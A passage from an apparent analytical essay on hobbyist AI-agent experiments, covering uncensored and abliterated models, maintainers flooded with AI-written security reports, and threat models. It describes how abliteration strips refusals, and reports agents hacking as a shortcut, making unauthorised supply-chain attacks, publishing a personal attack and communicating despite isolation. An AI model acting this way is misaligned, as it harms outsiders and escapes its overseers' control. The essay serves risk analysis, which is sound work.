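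Most of these programs have probably attracted little interest. Together they had about 11,600 GitHub stars, an average of seven each, and more than a third of those stars belonged to 109 applications built on huihui-ai's models. The total is also a poor measure of how many people run agents on uncensored models, because the largest group of programs is chatbots.

### The producers' reasons

A few prominent producers have explained themselves. The hundreds who published one model mostly have not, so the reasons below may not be typical.

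Hartford, who created Dolphin, gives the fullest defence of removing safety tuning in *Uncensored Models*. Many early open models learned from ChatGPT's answers and so picked up its values, which Hartford describes as those of American popular culture with a progressive slant. Hartford argues that other countries, religions and political parties deserve their own models, and that anyone who wants to build one needs a starting point without somebody else's values in it.

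The essay also argues that refusals get in the way of legitimate uses. A novelist may need a character who commits murder, erotic role-play is legal, and wanting to know how a bomb works is very different from building one. It also appeals to ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." Hartford sums up the purpose of uncensored models as "science and freedom and composability and sexy stories and the lulz". "The lulz", internet slang for amusement, is the closest link between these producers and people who run agents for fun.

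Labonne (2024), in *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, is more moderate. He calls refusals crucial for preventing misuse but complains that they make a model less flexible. Weidmann's reasons are more political. He told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public, that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, and that this creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He also fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay in power permanently. He sees AI as a tool for finding and processing information, much like a search engine, and says criminals use it as they use other tools.

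People also remove safety tuning for practical reasons. Some users complain that mainstream models refuse innocuous requests. Security researchers may need a model that will discuss attacks, and police could use one to simulate a terrorist plot. Privacy is a reason to run a model at home but doesn't require removing the refusals, because the unaltered model is just as private.

### The objections

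Critics point first to criminals and extremists. Michigan Public reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended Heretic to a user who wanted help with scam calls. These are anecdotes, and the first may have been a boast, but they show that uncensored models appeal to people with much worse motives than curiosity.

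Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counter-terrorism research centre, worries more about the encouragement abliterated models give than the information they provide. He describes such models responding to a plan to build a bomb by calling it a great idea, and fears the effect on someone who has no one else to talk to. His concern applies to hobbyists too, because it involves a user who may have started with no fixed intention.

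Responding to critics, Weidmann told the reporter Stokel-Walker that removing a model's safeguards just "turns a model into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but that offering the stripped model to everybody is different. Andrew Arditi, whose research made the most popular method possible, said he felt "a bit torn".

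Hartford had set out to remove "biased" answers as well as refusals, and one reader of the essay asked how anyone could identify biased answers without introducing a bias of their own. This objection doesn't refute the essay's case for letting each group choose its own values, but it does mean that an uncensored model is not neutral.

The ownership argument is strong for a chatbot but much weaker for an agent. A private story on someone's own computer affects nobody else, and Hartford concedes that it is good for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions. The essay compares a model to a toaster, a car and a knife, and ends with the warning "You are responsible for whatever you do with the output". That assumes a person reads the output and decides what to do with it, but an agent may act on the output before its owner has seen it.

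### What abliteration does to a model

Producers can remove refusals by retraining a model to comply or by blending it with one that already does. The most popular method on Hugging Face is now abliteration. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that refusal in many chat models depends largely on a single pattern in the model's internal activity. Abliteration changes the model's parameters to suppress that pattern without retraining, and its users hope everything else about the model will stay the same.

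Editing a model to stop refusing does not by itself make it good at the requested task. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites an experiment in which such an edit raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47%, but its score on security tasks only from 46% to 50%.

The results also vary from model to model. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74% of unsafe requests. Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3, a recent Chinese open-weight model, complied with every harmful request in one set of tests when Anthropic tested it without its safety restrictions.

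Newer models do not consistently resist the edit better than older ones. When Young compared releases from the same developers, the result depended on the pair of models, the method and the effort allowed. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) found that a small model kept most of its refusals after the edit when its training data had combined several kinds of safety material, but nobody knows whether this would hold for larger models.

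### Different decisions where there was nothing to refuse

If abliteration removed only refusals, it would not affect an agent's ordinary work. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) tested this by comparing two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, with versions that huihui-ai had abliterated.

Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read analysts' reports and a debate about a company on the Warsaw stock exchange, then bet on whether the share price would rise or fall. The models worked through 60 companies over 18 weeks, five times each, making 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in all. Both versions of a model read the same material, and hardly anyone can predict share prices a week ahead, so a steady difference between their bets would reflect the model's inclinations rather than its skill.

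The two original models made 10,800 decisions between them without refusing once, so the edit had no refusals to remove. The edited models still decided differently. Abliterated Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. The gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, so the market's overall rise during the period doesn't explain it.

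The models also had to write a short criticism of their own decision. After the edit, these criticisms were a few words longer but contained fewer words expressing doubt, which fell from about 3.5 to 1.3 per hundred for Qwen and from 3.7 to 2.7 for Gemma. Qwen also looked beyond the coming week much more often. None of the four models beat the market.

After the edit, average stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 rose by 0.109 for Qwen and fell by 0.008 for Gemma. Fafuła takes this difference as evidence that the edit causes collateral damage, because merely removing inhibitions should make both models more confident. But Gemma's fall is less than one hundredth of the scale, so it is weak support for that argument. The pattern behind refusals may also carry some general caution, so that suppressing it makes a model more hopeful about everything. Fafuła accepts that the optimism could reflect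 a broader tendency to be positive or agreeable.

The finding about optimism is the most reliable, because Fafuła had registered that prediction before collecting the data. A second registered prediction, about low confidence, failed. The results on length and doubtful wording came from analyses that Fafuła treats as exploratory.

The study is also limited because all the edited models came from one producer, huihui-ai, whose exact method is not fully public, so the changes may be peculiar to its work. That matters less to a hobbyist, who is quite likely to download one of huihui-ai's models. The test used one task, one role and one language, Polish. Although the reports came from a chain of AI agents, the models under test had no tools and took no actions, so nobody has yet shown that the same shift occurs in an agent on the open internet.

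If it does carry over, even a small lean towards "yes" could add up, because an agent may make hundreds of unsupervised decisions about whether a plan will work or a message will be welcome. An operator who skims the agent's reports for signs of doubt would also find fewer of them. In these tests, the missing doubt did not reflect surer judgement, since the edited models were no more consistent in their decisions than the originals.

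Fafuła also found that the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated formatting file, which garbled the instructions given to the model, and had to discard an entire set of results. A hobbyist who used the same download in the same way could have the same problem without noticing, and might attribute the agent's odd behaviour to its personality.

### Would an uncensored model have made the known cases worse?

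Stripping safety tuning would probably have changed little in most of the cases described so far. Thanking a programmer, booking a gym class, listing the machines on a network and fixing a bug do not look harmful, so the models had no reason to refuse. AI Village and the gym agent used models with their safety tuning in place. MJ Rathbun's model is unknown, but its persona file was tame.

Truth Terminal comes closest to an exception, because its creator had retrained an open-weight model. It may have needed looser tuning than commercial models have to make its obscene jokes, but not to endorse a cryptocurrency.

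ChaosGPT is the only case in which a refusal visibly hindered the agent. With an uncensored model, its assistant would presumably have complied, but its tools would have been no more dangerous.

Refusals may matter more when the request comes from someone other than the operator. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested refused some harmful requests from strangers. An uncensored model might well have complied, since the edit applies no matter who is asking. Someone who removes a model's refusals to get franker answers may therefore also be making it more obedient to anyone who can message it. None of the studies above tested this.

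The known cases are also biased towards hosted models, because local ones leave no record with any company. Uncensored models could be causing trouble that nobody has traced to them. They are most likely to matter when an operator gives an agent a destructive goal as a joke, because a model with its safety tuning intact might refuse.

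## How much harm could such experiments do?

Hobbyists' agents have mostly wasted people's time so far. One published a personal attack on a volunteer, and others have run up bills or burdened services that strangers rely on, but nobody has traced a disaster to such an experiment. That record may be a poor guide to the future, because more people now run agents and the agents can do far more.

### The harm on record

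Wasted time is the most common harm. A thank-you email from AI Village took perhaps a minute to read, while Scott Shambaugh lost hours to Rathbun's post. Nobody records this time or pays the recipients for it, so it is easy to overlook.

Reputational damage is rarer and harder to undo, because an apology like Rathbun's doesn't reach everyone who read the original attack.

Operators have lost money too. One operator's attempt to index DN42 led to a bill of $6,531, most of which Amazon later waived. A bill at least goes to the person who can switch the agent off, whereas a stranger annoyed by the agent may have no way to contact that person.

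Agents can also overload a service that many people share, such as a mail server, a registration desk or a queue of bug reports, even when each agent adds very little. The best evidence of the combined load comes from people who maintain open-source software.

### Security reports to open-source maintainers

Open-source projects usually invite anyone to find and report security flaws in their code, and a maintainer then has to check whether each flaw is real. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, and a less popular one about one a month. By March 2026, some projects were getting hundreds at once.

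Robinson suggested that a report might take two to eight hours of unpaid work. At that rate, a hundred reports would take one person 5 to 20 weeks of full-time work. The reports have mainly gone to popular projects, which have more people to deal with them. A small project with one volunteer would cope much less well.

Most of the reports are worthless. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports it received in 2025 were legitimate. His team had to read at least 20 reports for each real flaw, which would take 40 to 160 hours at Robinson's rate. Stenberg closed curl's reward scheme. He began accepting reports again a month later but no longer paid for them.

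Many reports also repeat each other. A maintainer of Node.js, software that runs JavaScript outside a browser, says in the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland that AI now writes almost all the security reports the project receives, and that three to five duplicates usually arrive as well. Many people pointing similar models at the same code would produce this pattern. Each sender may think their report is new, because projects keep such reports private until they fix the flaw.

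Maintainers can't ignore the flood of reports, because some are important. According to CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), a report on a trivial or non-existent flaw may take hours or days to evaluate, and serious discoveries now arrive mixed in with the rest. The worst outcome, according to tianpan.co's *Your agents are cheap, maintainer attention isn't* (2026), is that a team gets so used to false reports that it misses a real one. Many small harms would then add up to a large one, since a single flaw in a popular program can expose everyone who uses it. The post presents this as a warning and cites no actual case.

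The same tools also do some good. Stenberg told a conference in early 2026 that AI sometimes finds flaws other tools have missed (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). The security company Aisle used its agent to find three flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

How much of the flood comes from hobbyist experimenters is unclear. Axios blames OpenClaw for making it worse, because almost anyone can now set up an agent to search for flaws and send the reports by itself. But OpenClaw first appeared in November 2025, so it can explain little of Stenberg's figure for that year. Some senders wanted the reward money, which is why Stenberg stopped paying it. Others may want a reputation. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) describes an agent called Kai Gritun that emailed a maintainer to offer code, citing its previously accepted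 contributions. The security company Socket worries that someone could use trust built this way to slip harmful code into important software. Robinson noticed that many senders can't answer basic questions about the flaws they report, but that would be true of careless bounty hunters as well as curious beginners.

### One bad run among many

An experiment that is very unlikely to go badly wrong can still be a problem if enough people try it. Suppose that each run of an agent has a chance p of causing serious harm, and that no run affects any other. The chance that one run causes no serious harm is 1 − p. The chance that N runs all cause none is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of serious harm from at least one of them is:

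1 − (1 − p)^N

Nobody has measured p. The figures in this table are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| Invented chance of serious harm per run | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10% | about 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 0.1% | about 1% | about 10% |

At least thousands of people have probably tried such an experiment, some of them several times, so 10,000 runs is plausible. Whether that many runs would make serious harm likely or very unlikely depends on p, which is much less certain.

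The formula also wrongly assumes that the runs are independent. Many agents use the same few models and scaffolds, so one faulty update could make thousands of them misbehave at once, much as one programming mistake in the Morris worm slowed thousands of computers. In an extreme case, a fault that affects every run might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring. The chance of any harm would then stay at 1 in 10,000 however many people took part, but if the fault occurred, every run would cause harm. Shared faults therefore make harmful incidents rarer than the formula suggests, but much worse.

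Agents can also influence each other. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Techdirt, 2026) reports that during tests in the summer of 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and worked together. If contact between agents makes each one more dangerous, p rises with the number of agents, and the formula's answer is too low. The answer is too high if people learn from the first bad run and prevent the next.

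Finally, p is an average over very different operators. Most may run a cautious set-up that could hardly hurt anyone, and most of the risk could come from the few who give a powerful agent a reckless goal and all their passwords.

### The unilateralist's curse

There is a general reason to expect that somebody will run the reckless experiment. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who want only what is best for everyone, and who could each take a step that would significantly affect the others. If each person relies on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is good for the group.

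This happens because people estimate the danger differently and only one of them has to act. Those who judge it correctly or overestimate it hold back, so whoever underestimates it most decides. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the bidder who values the item most wins and may well pay too much.

By the formula above, the curse grows with the size of the group. Suppose an experiment is a bad idea, and each person who considers it has a 1 in 20 chance (again an invented figure) of wrongly thinking it safe. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 23% in a group of 5 and about 92% in a group of 50, even though people are equally careful in both groups.

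Rathbun's operator made this kind of mistake by expecting the agent to cause maintainers only minor inconvenience. Other people may have considered the same experiment and dropped it because they foresaw more trouble, but such decisions go unreported.

The unilateralist's curse applies best to a dramatic stunt with a powerful model, which many people could attempt and most would think unwise. It fits other experiments less well because it concerns actions that affect a whole group, and most agents affect only a few people. It also assumes that people have weighed the danger, which someone who installs OpenClaw on a whim may not have done.

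Bostrom and colleagues' remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people give some weight to the fact that others in their position have held back. One reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't support this principle. People who ignored the consensus have often done a lot of good. This is a fair objection to conformity as a general rule, but it is weaker here because a hobbyist can usually satisfy their curiosity on a closed network, and so loses little by staying off the open internet.

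### What agents can do now

In 2023 ChaosGPT could do little more than search the web and post to Twitter. Tests of hacking ability show most clearly how much has changed since then. This ability matters even when the operator has no interest in hacking, because an agent may hack as a shortcut, as the gym-booking agent did.

AISI, the UK institute whose own agents misbehaved in July 2026, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

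AISI then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy. Earlier ranges had a weak path for the models to find, but this one had none, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and that its fastest run took just over five hours and about $50. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

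These costs are within a hobbyist's budget. The bill for the DN42 scan was nearly 40 times the typical cost of breaking into Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra. But a hobbyist couldn't simply repeat the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start.

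AISI had also told the models to break in. For hobbyists, how often an agent attacks something without being asked matters more. In September AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain (the shared code from which other programs are built) more often than earlier OpenAI models. This suggests that more capable models aren't automatically more restrained.

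Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed models. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in October 2026 at six to seven months. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on an index that combines several hacking tests (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The best closed models had scored 157 in March and 165 in April, and reached 171 by October. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

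The gap looks smaller for general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each leading open-weight model's score. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177.

Kimi has also done well on hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new cyber ranges. Claude Mythos 5 is a closed model from June 2026, about five months before Kimi's parameters became public. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. In July AISI had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. If that gap holds, people will be able to download a model that hacks as well as GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and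 June 2027. Anyone who downloads it will be able to remove its safeguards, and it will be impossible to recall.

Few hobbyists will run such a model at home, because Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer. But people can rent the hardware, and smaller models are improving.

### Reasons not to be alarmed

Since 2023 hobbyists have run many agents, some with openly destructive goals, without causing a catastrophe. This is evidence that the risk per run is low, but it doesn't show how low. Suppose there have been 10,000 runs. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000 per run, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none. Seeing none would be surprising only if the chance per run were above about 3 in 10,000, which would make the odds of that result less than 5%. The early runs are also weak evidence about today's agents, because the models they used couldn't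 have broken into a well-defended network.

Another reason for calm is that criminals have the same tools and try much harder to do damage. In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI, which it attributed partly to cheap, capable open models. But the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). If criminals have managed only faster versions of familiar attacks, hobbyists who mean no harm should do less damage. Defences against criminals should also stop a hobbyist's stray agent.

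This is convincing for break-ins, where hobbyists probably account for a small part of the total. But an agent can still get into other people's systems when its user means no harm. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means. Those testers had asked for hacking, though, which few hobbyists do. The comparison with criminals is also less useful for the harms hobbyists have actually caused, since better network security wouldn't have stopped Rathbun's post or shortened a maintainer's queue.

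The hope that public failures will teach people to be careful has only limited support. AI Village changed its rules only after well-known programmers complained, and the DN42 operator resolved only to use a better agent next time. New people also keep starting such experiments without having heard of either case.

The affected communities seem to learn faster. DN42 decided to admit only real people, and some open-source projects now reject AI-assisted code or automatically close outsiders' contributions. These rules work, but as tianpan.co points out, a project that shuts out careless agents may also turn away someone with a fix that its users need.

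### Which estimates would decide the matter

The hobbyists' share of the small harms is unknown. Projects could ask people who send security reports whether they had checked the flaw themselves and why they were looking for it. Stopping experimenters would help maintainers a great deal if they sent half of the worthless reports, but hardly at all if they sent 2%.

The most useful figure for judging serious harm would be how often a current agent badly hurts an outsider when it has a harmless but open-ended goal and its normal safeguards. The Zero Energy test doesn't provide this figure because it measured what models can do when told to attack. Jones and colleagues came closer in a 2026 study, but they searched for wording that would make agents fail. Companies that host models could estimate the rate from a random sample of their customers' agent sessions, although this would miss agents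 that run on local models.

Even a rough estimate of how often these experiments cause serious accidents would help. If hobbyists run 10,000 of them a year, a rate of 1 in a million would mean about one serious accident a century, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about one a year.

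## Is curiosity a separate threat model?

The main argument for treating curiosity as a separate threat model is that experimenters want to be surprised. A criminal or an ordinary user would consider an agent broken if it abandoned its task for something else. An experimenter has a reason to keep it running when its behaviour becomes strange, which is often when it starts to bother other people.

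### Three operators compared

The table shows how each kind of operator typically behaves. Individuals vary a good deal.

| | Malicious operator | Erring ordinary user | Hobbyist experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | To harm someone or profit at their expense | To get an errand done | To see what the agent does |
| Choice of target | Picks victims for their money, their data or a grudge | Picks nobody, but the agent may harm whoever is in the way | Usually picks nobody and lets the agent choose whom to approach |
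| Concealment | Usually hides the attack, their identity or both | Has no particular reason to hide | Often shows the agent off, but may stay anonymous |
| Persistence | Continues while the attack seems worth the effort | Continues until the errand is done | Has no natural end point, and the agent may outlast the operator's interest |
| Response to warnings | Looks for a way round them | Usually tries to stop the agent | Varies, and may find the trouble interesting |
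| What makes them stop | Success, arrest or rising costs | A finished errand or an obvious mistake | Boredom, a large bill, public anger or a direct request |

Motive normally helps defenders guess who is at risk. Casey (2015), in *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense*, a paper on security planning at Intel, notes that organised criminals generally take what they can easily turn into cash, and that people who want notoriety ignore targets nobody would notice. An errand also limits the likely victims. The gym agent, for example, mostly threatened people who wanted the same classes. Knowing that an operator is curious helps much less in predicting whom the agent will bother. MJ Rathbun's operator named no software project, so almost anyone who maintained scientific code could have been the one to reject the agent's work.

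Hobbyists' openness is only partly reassuring. Rathbun and ChaosGPT were openly AI agents, but their operators stayed anonymous, so people had nobody to complain to.

Casey contrasts the persistence of a spy, who works quietly for years out of nationalism, with that of a vandal "out for kicks", who attacks intensely, quickly loses interest and moves on. A scheduled agent, though, keeps running after its operator loses interest. Ordinary users can forget an agent too, but theirs is more likely to have finished its task by then.

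The clearest contrast is in how people react to trouble. Summer Yue ran to her computer to stop her agent, whereas Rathbun's operator knew of the complaints and left the agent running for days. But people who experiment out of curiosity sometimes try to limit the harm too. Robert Morris tried to warn people about his worm, and AI Village's organisers stopped their agents' emails.

The evidence on how hobbyists respond to warnings comes largely from one anonymous operator, whose account nobody can check. That operator shut the agent down once Shambaugh asked directly, a request that a determined criminal would have ignored. It is plausible that curious people keep dangerous agents running, but so far the argument rests mostly on what they want.

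### Misuse or accident?

Writers on AI risk commonly separate misuse, in which someone uses AI to do harm, from accidents, in which nobody intended the harm. Hobbyist experiments don't fit neatly into either category, because the operator may deliberately choose a reckless goal without wanting the damage that follows.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts risks into four categories by cause: malicious use (intentional), competitive races (structural), organisational failures (accidental) and AI systems that escape human control (internal). ChaosGPT appears under malicious use, right after the warning that "Malicious actors could intentionally create rogue AIs." Its stated goal was malicious, but the paper doesn't discuss why its operator ran it. Broadcasting the attempt on YouTube fits a joke or a demonstration better than a serious plan for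 mass murder.

Hendrycks and colleagues' summary of why people might release powerful AIs lists a desire to cause harm, a belief in accelerating technology and a belief that AIs deserve rights, but not curiosity or amusement. Their accident category doesn't fit hobbyists either, because it concerns the organisations that develop and deploy advanced AI. Their warning that recklessness can be as dangerous as malice is closer, but their example is a research team that publishes a biology model in the hope of saving lives. That team has at least weighed a benefit to others against the risk.

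*How Rogue AIs may Arise*, an essay from the same spring by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, describes several routes to an AI that could harm a large part of humanity. Someone might build one to kill people. A company or an army might build an agent that adopts a harmful subgoal. Researchers might be so fascinated by human-like machines that they give them too much independence, or competition might favour ever more autonomous systems. Bengio mentions that "thousands or millions of researchers, engineers or hackers" will play with code and prompts, but only as a source of random changes for competition to select from, like mutations in evolution.

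Bengio's account of harmful subgoals could include hobbyists, since an agent can choose a harmful method whoever set its goal. Their omission matters more for his remedies. He recommends reducing poverty and injustice, improving education and widening access to mental health care so that fewer people would want a genocidal AI. These measures would do little to stop a contented programmer from experimenting out of curiosity.

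### People who want to "see what would happen"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom names curiosity as a possible motive in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and argues that in a large enough population somebody would use one. He suggests they might do it out of hatred or delusion, for revenge or extortion, "or perhaps even just to see what would happen". He calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves "the apocalyptic residual". In a note, he adds that curiosity already seems to motivate some damaging cyberattacks, although far fewer people would be willing to set off a bomb.

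But the curious bomber in this story knows what the bomb will do, whereas Rathbun's operator expected only minor inconvenience. Bostrom has another category for disasters that require no ill will, in which "normally responsible" people check a new technology in the ordinary way and miss a hidden danger. A hobbyist falls somewhere between these cases, knowing less about the outcome than the bomber and checking less than the responsible people do.

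Another of Bostrom's categories covers harms that are tiny individually but disastrous together, such as a more severe version of global warming. The many worthless security reports sent to open-source projects add up in the same way, on a much smaller scale. But Bostrom's polluters all respond to ordinary incentives such as money and convenience, whereas some of the people sending reports may only be experimenting.

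These distinctions affect which interventions might help. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who replied to Bostrom, proposes shrinking the apocalyptic residual through "antitotalitarian deradicalization and deprogramming". That could make sense for fanatics, but someone who only wants to see what happens has no extremist ideology to give up.

### Intel's types and RAND's levels

Security specialists have classified the people they defend against in more practical ways. Casey (2007), in *Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks*, set out 22 types of people who might damage Intel's computers or data. Each has a different combination of eight attributes, including intent, access, skill and how far the person tries to hide. (Casey calls these people "threat agents", but they are humans, not software.)

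Only three of the types are non-hostile, and all are insiders: the reckless employee, the untrained employee and the business partner who looks after Intel's confidential material badly. Casey counts people as non-hostile only if they are friendly and intend to protect Intel's assets, which excludes a stranger with no feelings about Intel whose agent blunders into its systems. The closest outsiders are the "cyber vandal", who enjoys breaking in or destroying things, and the "sensationalist", who will use any method to get attention, but Casey classes both as hostile.

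Casey's 2015 paper added ten motives. "Personal satisfaction" includes intrusive curiosity and thrill-seeking, and the paper's example is children who break into a building for the excitement of going where they are not allowed. "Accidental" covers people with good or harmless intentions who cause harm anyway. A hobbyist experimenter could have both motives. But the paper's table of 18 types omits the non-hostile ones, and none of the types it includes has personal satisfaction as its defining motive. Casey had no reason in 2015 to combine the two motives into a type for hobbyist experimenters.

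*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research institute RAND, ranks attackers by their resources and ability and leaves out motive. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same five-level scale to work out how AI companies could protect their research ideas. The lowest level is roughly one person with limited security expertise, several days and up to $1,000. The highest is about 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

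RAND puts many "hobbyist hackers" in the lowest level. The word "hobbyist" is misleading here because RAND's hobbyists are trying to break in, and most hobbyist experimenters are not. Cheap agents have also weakened the link between money and ability. RAND's amateur could pay for the computing used in a Zero Energy break-in, which is far beyond what RAND assumes an amateur can do, though the model's safeguards were off in that test.

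### Two classifications made for agents

In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested agents that control a robot arm and sorted the dangers into three groups by where the harmful intent comes from. In the first, a "benign-unaware" user makes a reasonable request without realising that it is dangerous, such as asking the robot to wipe a power strip when the cloth is wet. In the second, a malicious user wants the harm. In the third, the user is innocent, but an outsider has planted an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email.

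Sun and Zhang expect an agent to refuse a malicious user. With an unaware user, they expect it to notice the danger, then either decline or explain the problem and wait for confirmation. None of the models did either in the simulated tests. An explanation works if people change their minds once they know the risk, but an experimenter may understand the warning and confirm the action anyway to see the result. Such a person is neither unaware nor malicious in the ordinary sense.

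Zhang and Jiang (2026) argue in *Owner-Harm* that most safety tests for agents focus on criminals who use an agent against third parties. They study agents that harm their owners, and list eight ways this can happen, including leaking passwords, destroying files and acting without required approval. They define an agent as harming its owner if its actions leave things worse by the owner's standards.

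The DN42 scan fits the definition because its operator ended up with a large bill. Rathbun's attack fits badly because the definition doesn't count the harm to Scott Shambaugh, and it might treat the operator as better off if they enjoyed the spectacle. Acting without approval is also hard to define when the operator has told the agent to stop asking for it. Zhang and Jiang are right that a well-meaning owner can be the victim, but in the most important hobbyist cases, such an owner's agent harms someone else.

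These gaps are not necessarily mistakes, since RAND was trying to prevent theft and Intel was trying to protect itself. A missing category matters only if adding it would lead someone to act differently.

### Can defenders ignore motive?

A victim can't see an operator's motive, as Shambaugh found. This is a good reason to plan, as RAND largely does, around what an agent can do rather than what its operator wants.

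Intel started with the same view. According to Casey, the original library left out motives because the team thought defences would be the same whether an attacker wanted fame or money. Using the library changed their minds. They found that motive affects whom people attack and how long they keep going, and that knowing it sometimes let defenders remove the threat altogether, for example by counselling a disgruntled employee before anything happened. Even RAND's estimates of which attacks are feasible take into account whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk.

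A threat model also doesn't require anyone to determine an individual's motives. A company that makes agent software can expect some of its customers to be experimenters without knowing which ones, and can design the product accordingly. The objection is much stronger for a maintainer faced with one hostile blog post, who has to respond to what the agent has done.

### Is the group too mixed?

Experimenters include curious students, people who want a large audience, and people who hope to make money or prove a point about AI. A single category may not be a useful way to describe them all.

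A category can be useful if its members call for a similar response. RAND's middle level includes criminal gangs, terrorists and disgruntled employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep RAND's explanation that defending against any of them takes a comparable investment, even though the specific measures only partly overlap. Experimenters have more in common than these groups do, because many of them, whatever their reasons, produce the same situation, in which an agent has an open-ended goal and nobody is ready to stop it. The people the agent contacts can't tell whether its operator left it on out of fascination or got bored and forgot about it.

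The mixture of motives is a bigger problem for anyone trying to change experimenters' behaviour. Casey began with four motives, hoping to fit each type of attacker under one, but ended up with ten motives and a set of modifiers. A campaign aimed at hobbyists would probably have the same difficulty sorting people by motive. A story about the trouble an agent caused might put off a curious student but encourage somebody who wants attention.

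### Is it just negligence?

The hardest objection to answer is that harm caused by curiosity is a form of negligence, not a separate threat. Negligence means failing to take the care a reasonable person would take, whatever the motive. If someone lets a dangerous dog run loose and it bites a neighbour, the neighbour has little reason to care whether the owner was curious or lazy.

But the usual remedies for negligence, such as training and clearer warnings, assume that the person wants to avoid the bad result. Intel's reckless employee bypasses a safeguard to save time, and would probably use one that took no time. An experimenter may remove a safeguard because it prevents the interesting behaviour, in which case making it more convenient wouldn't help.

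"Negligence" also covers people who need different treatment. *Our Approach*, the US research organisation MITRE's guide to insider threats, divides insiders who mean no harm into the negligent, the mistaken and the outsmarted. MITRE warns that calling them all negligent implies intent and blame, and that treating them that way can increase the risk. Hobbyists could belong to any of these groups. Someone who doesn't know that OpenClaw wakes their agent every half-hour is mistaken. A stranger who talks an agent into handing over private emails has outsmarted its operator. Someone who reads complaints for days and does nothing is at least negligent.

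This supports the objection as much as it weakens it. If most experimenters are making ordinary kinds of error, curiosity adds something new only for operators who understand the risk and continue because they want to see what happens. Rathbun's operator may have been one. Nobody knows how many others there are, and the number could be small.

### Where the category helps

The category is most useful for outreach. Experimenters don't want to hurt anyone, so evidence that agents hurt strangers gives them a reason to be careful, while a criminal would ignore it. Outreach can also point experimenters to closed networks.

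Treating curiosity as a separate threat model also helps designers choose default settings. Designers of software for errands can assume that most jobs will end. An experiment may never end, so designers of software for experiments need to decide what happens when the operator stops paying attention. Making runs expire unless the operator renews them would stop forgotten agents, but not agents whose operators are still fascinated.

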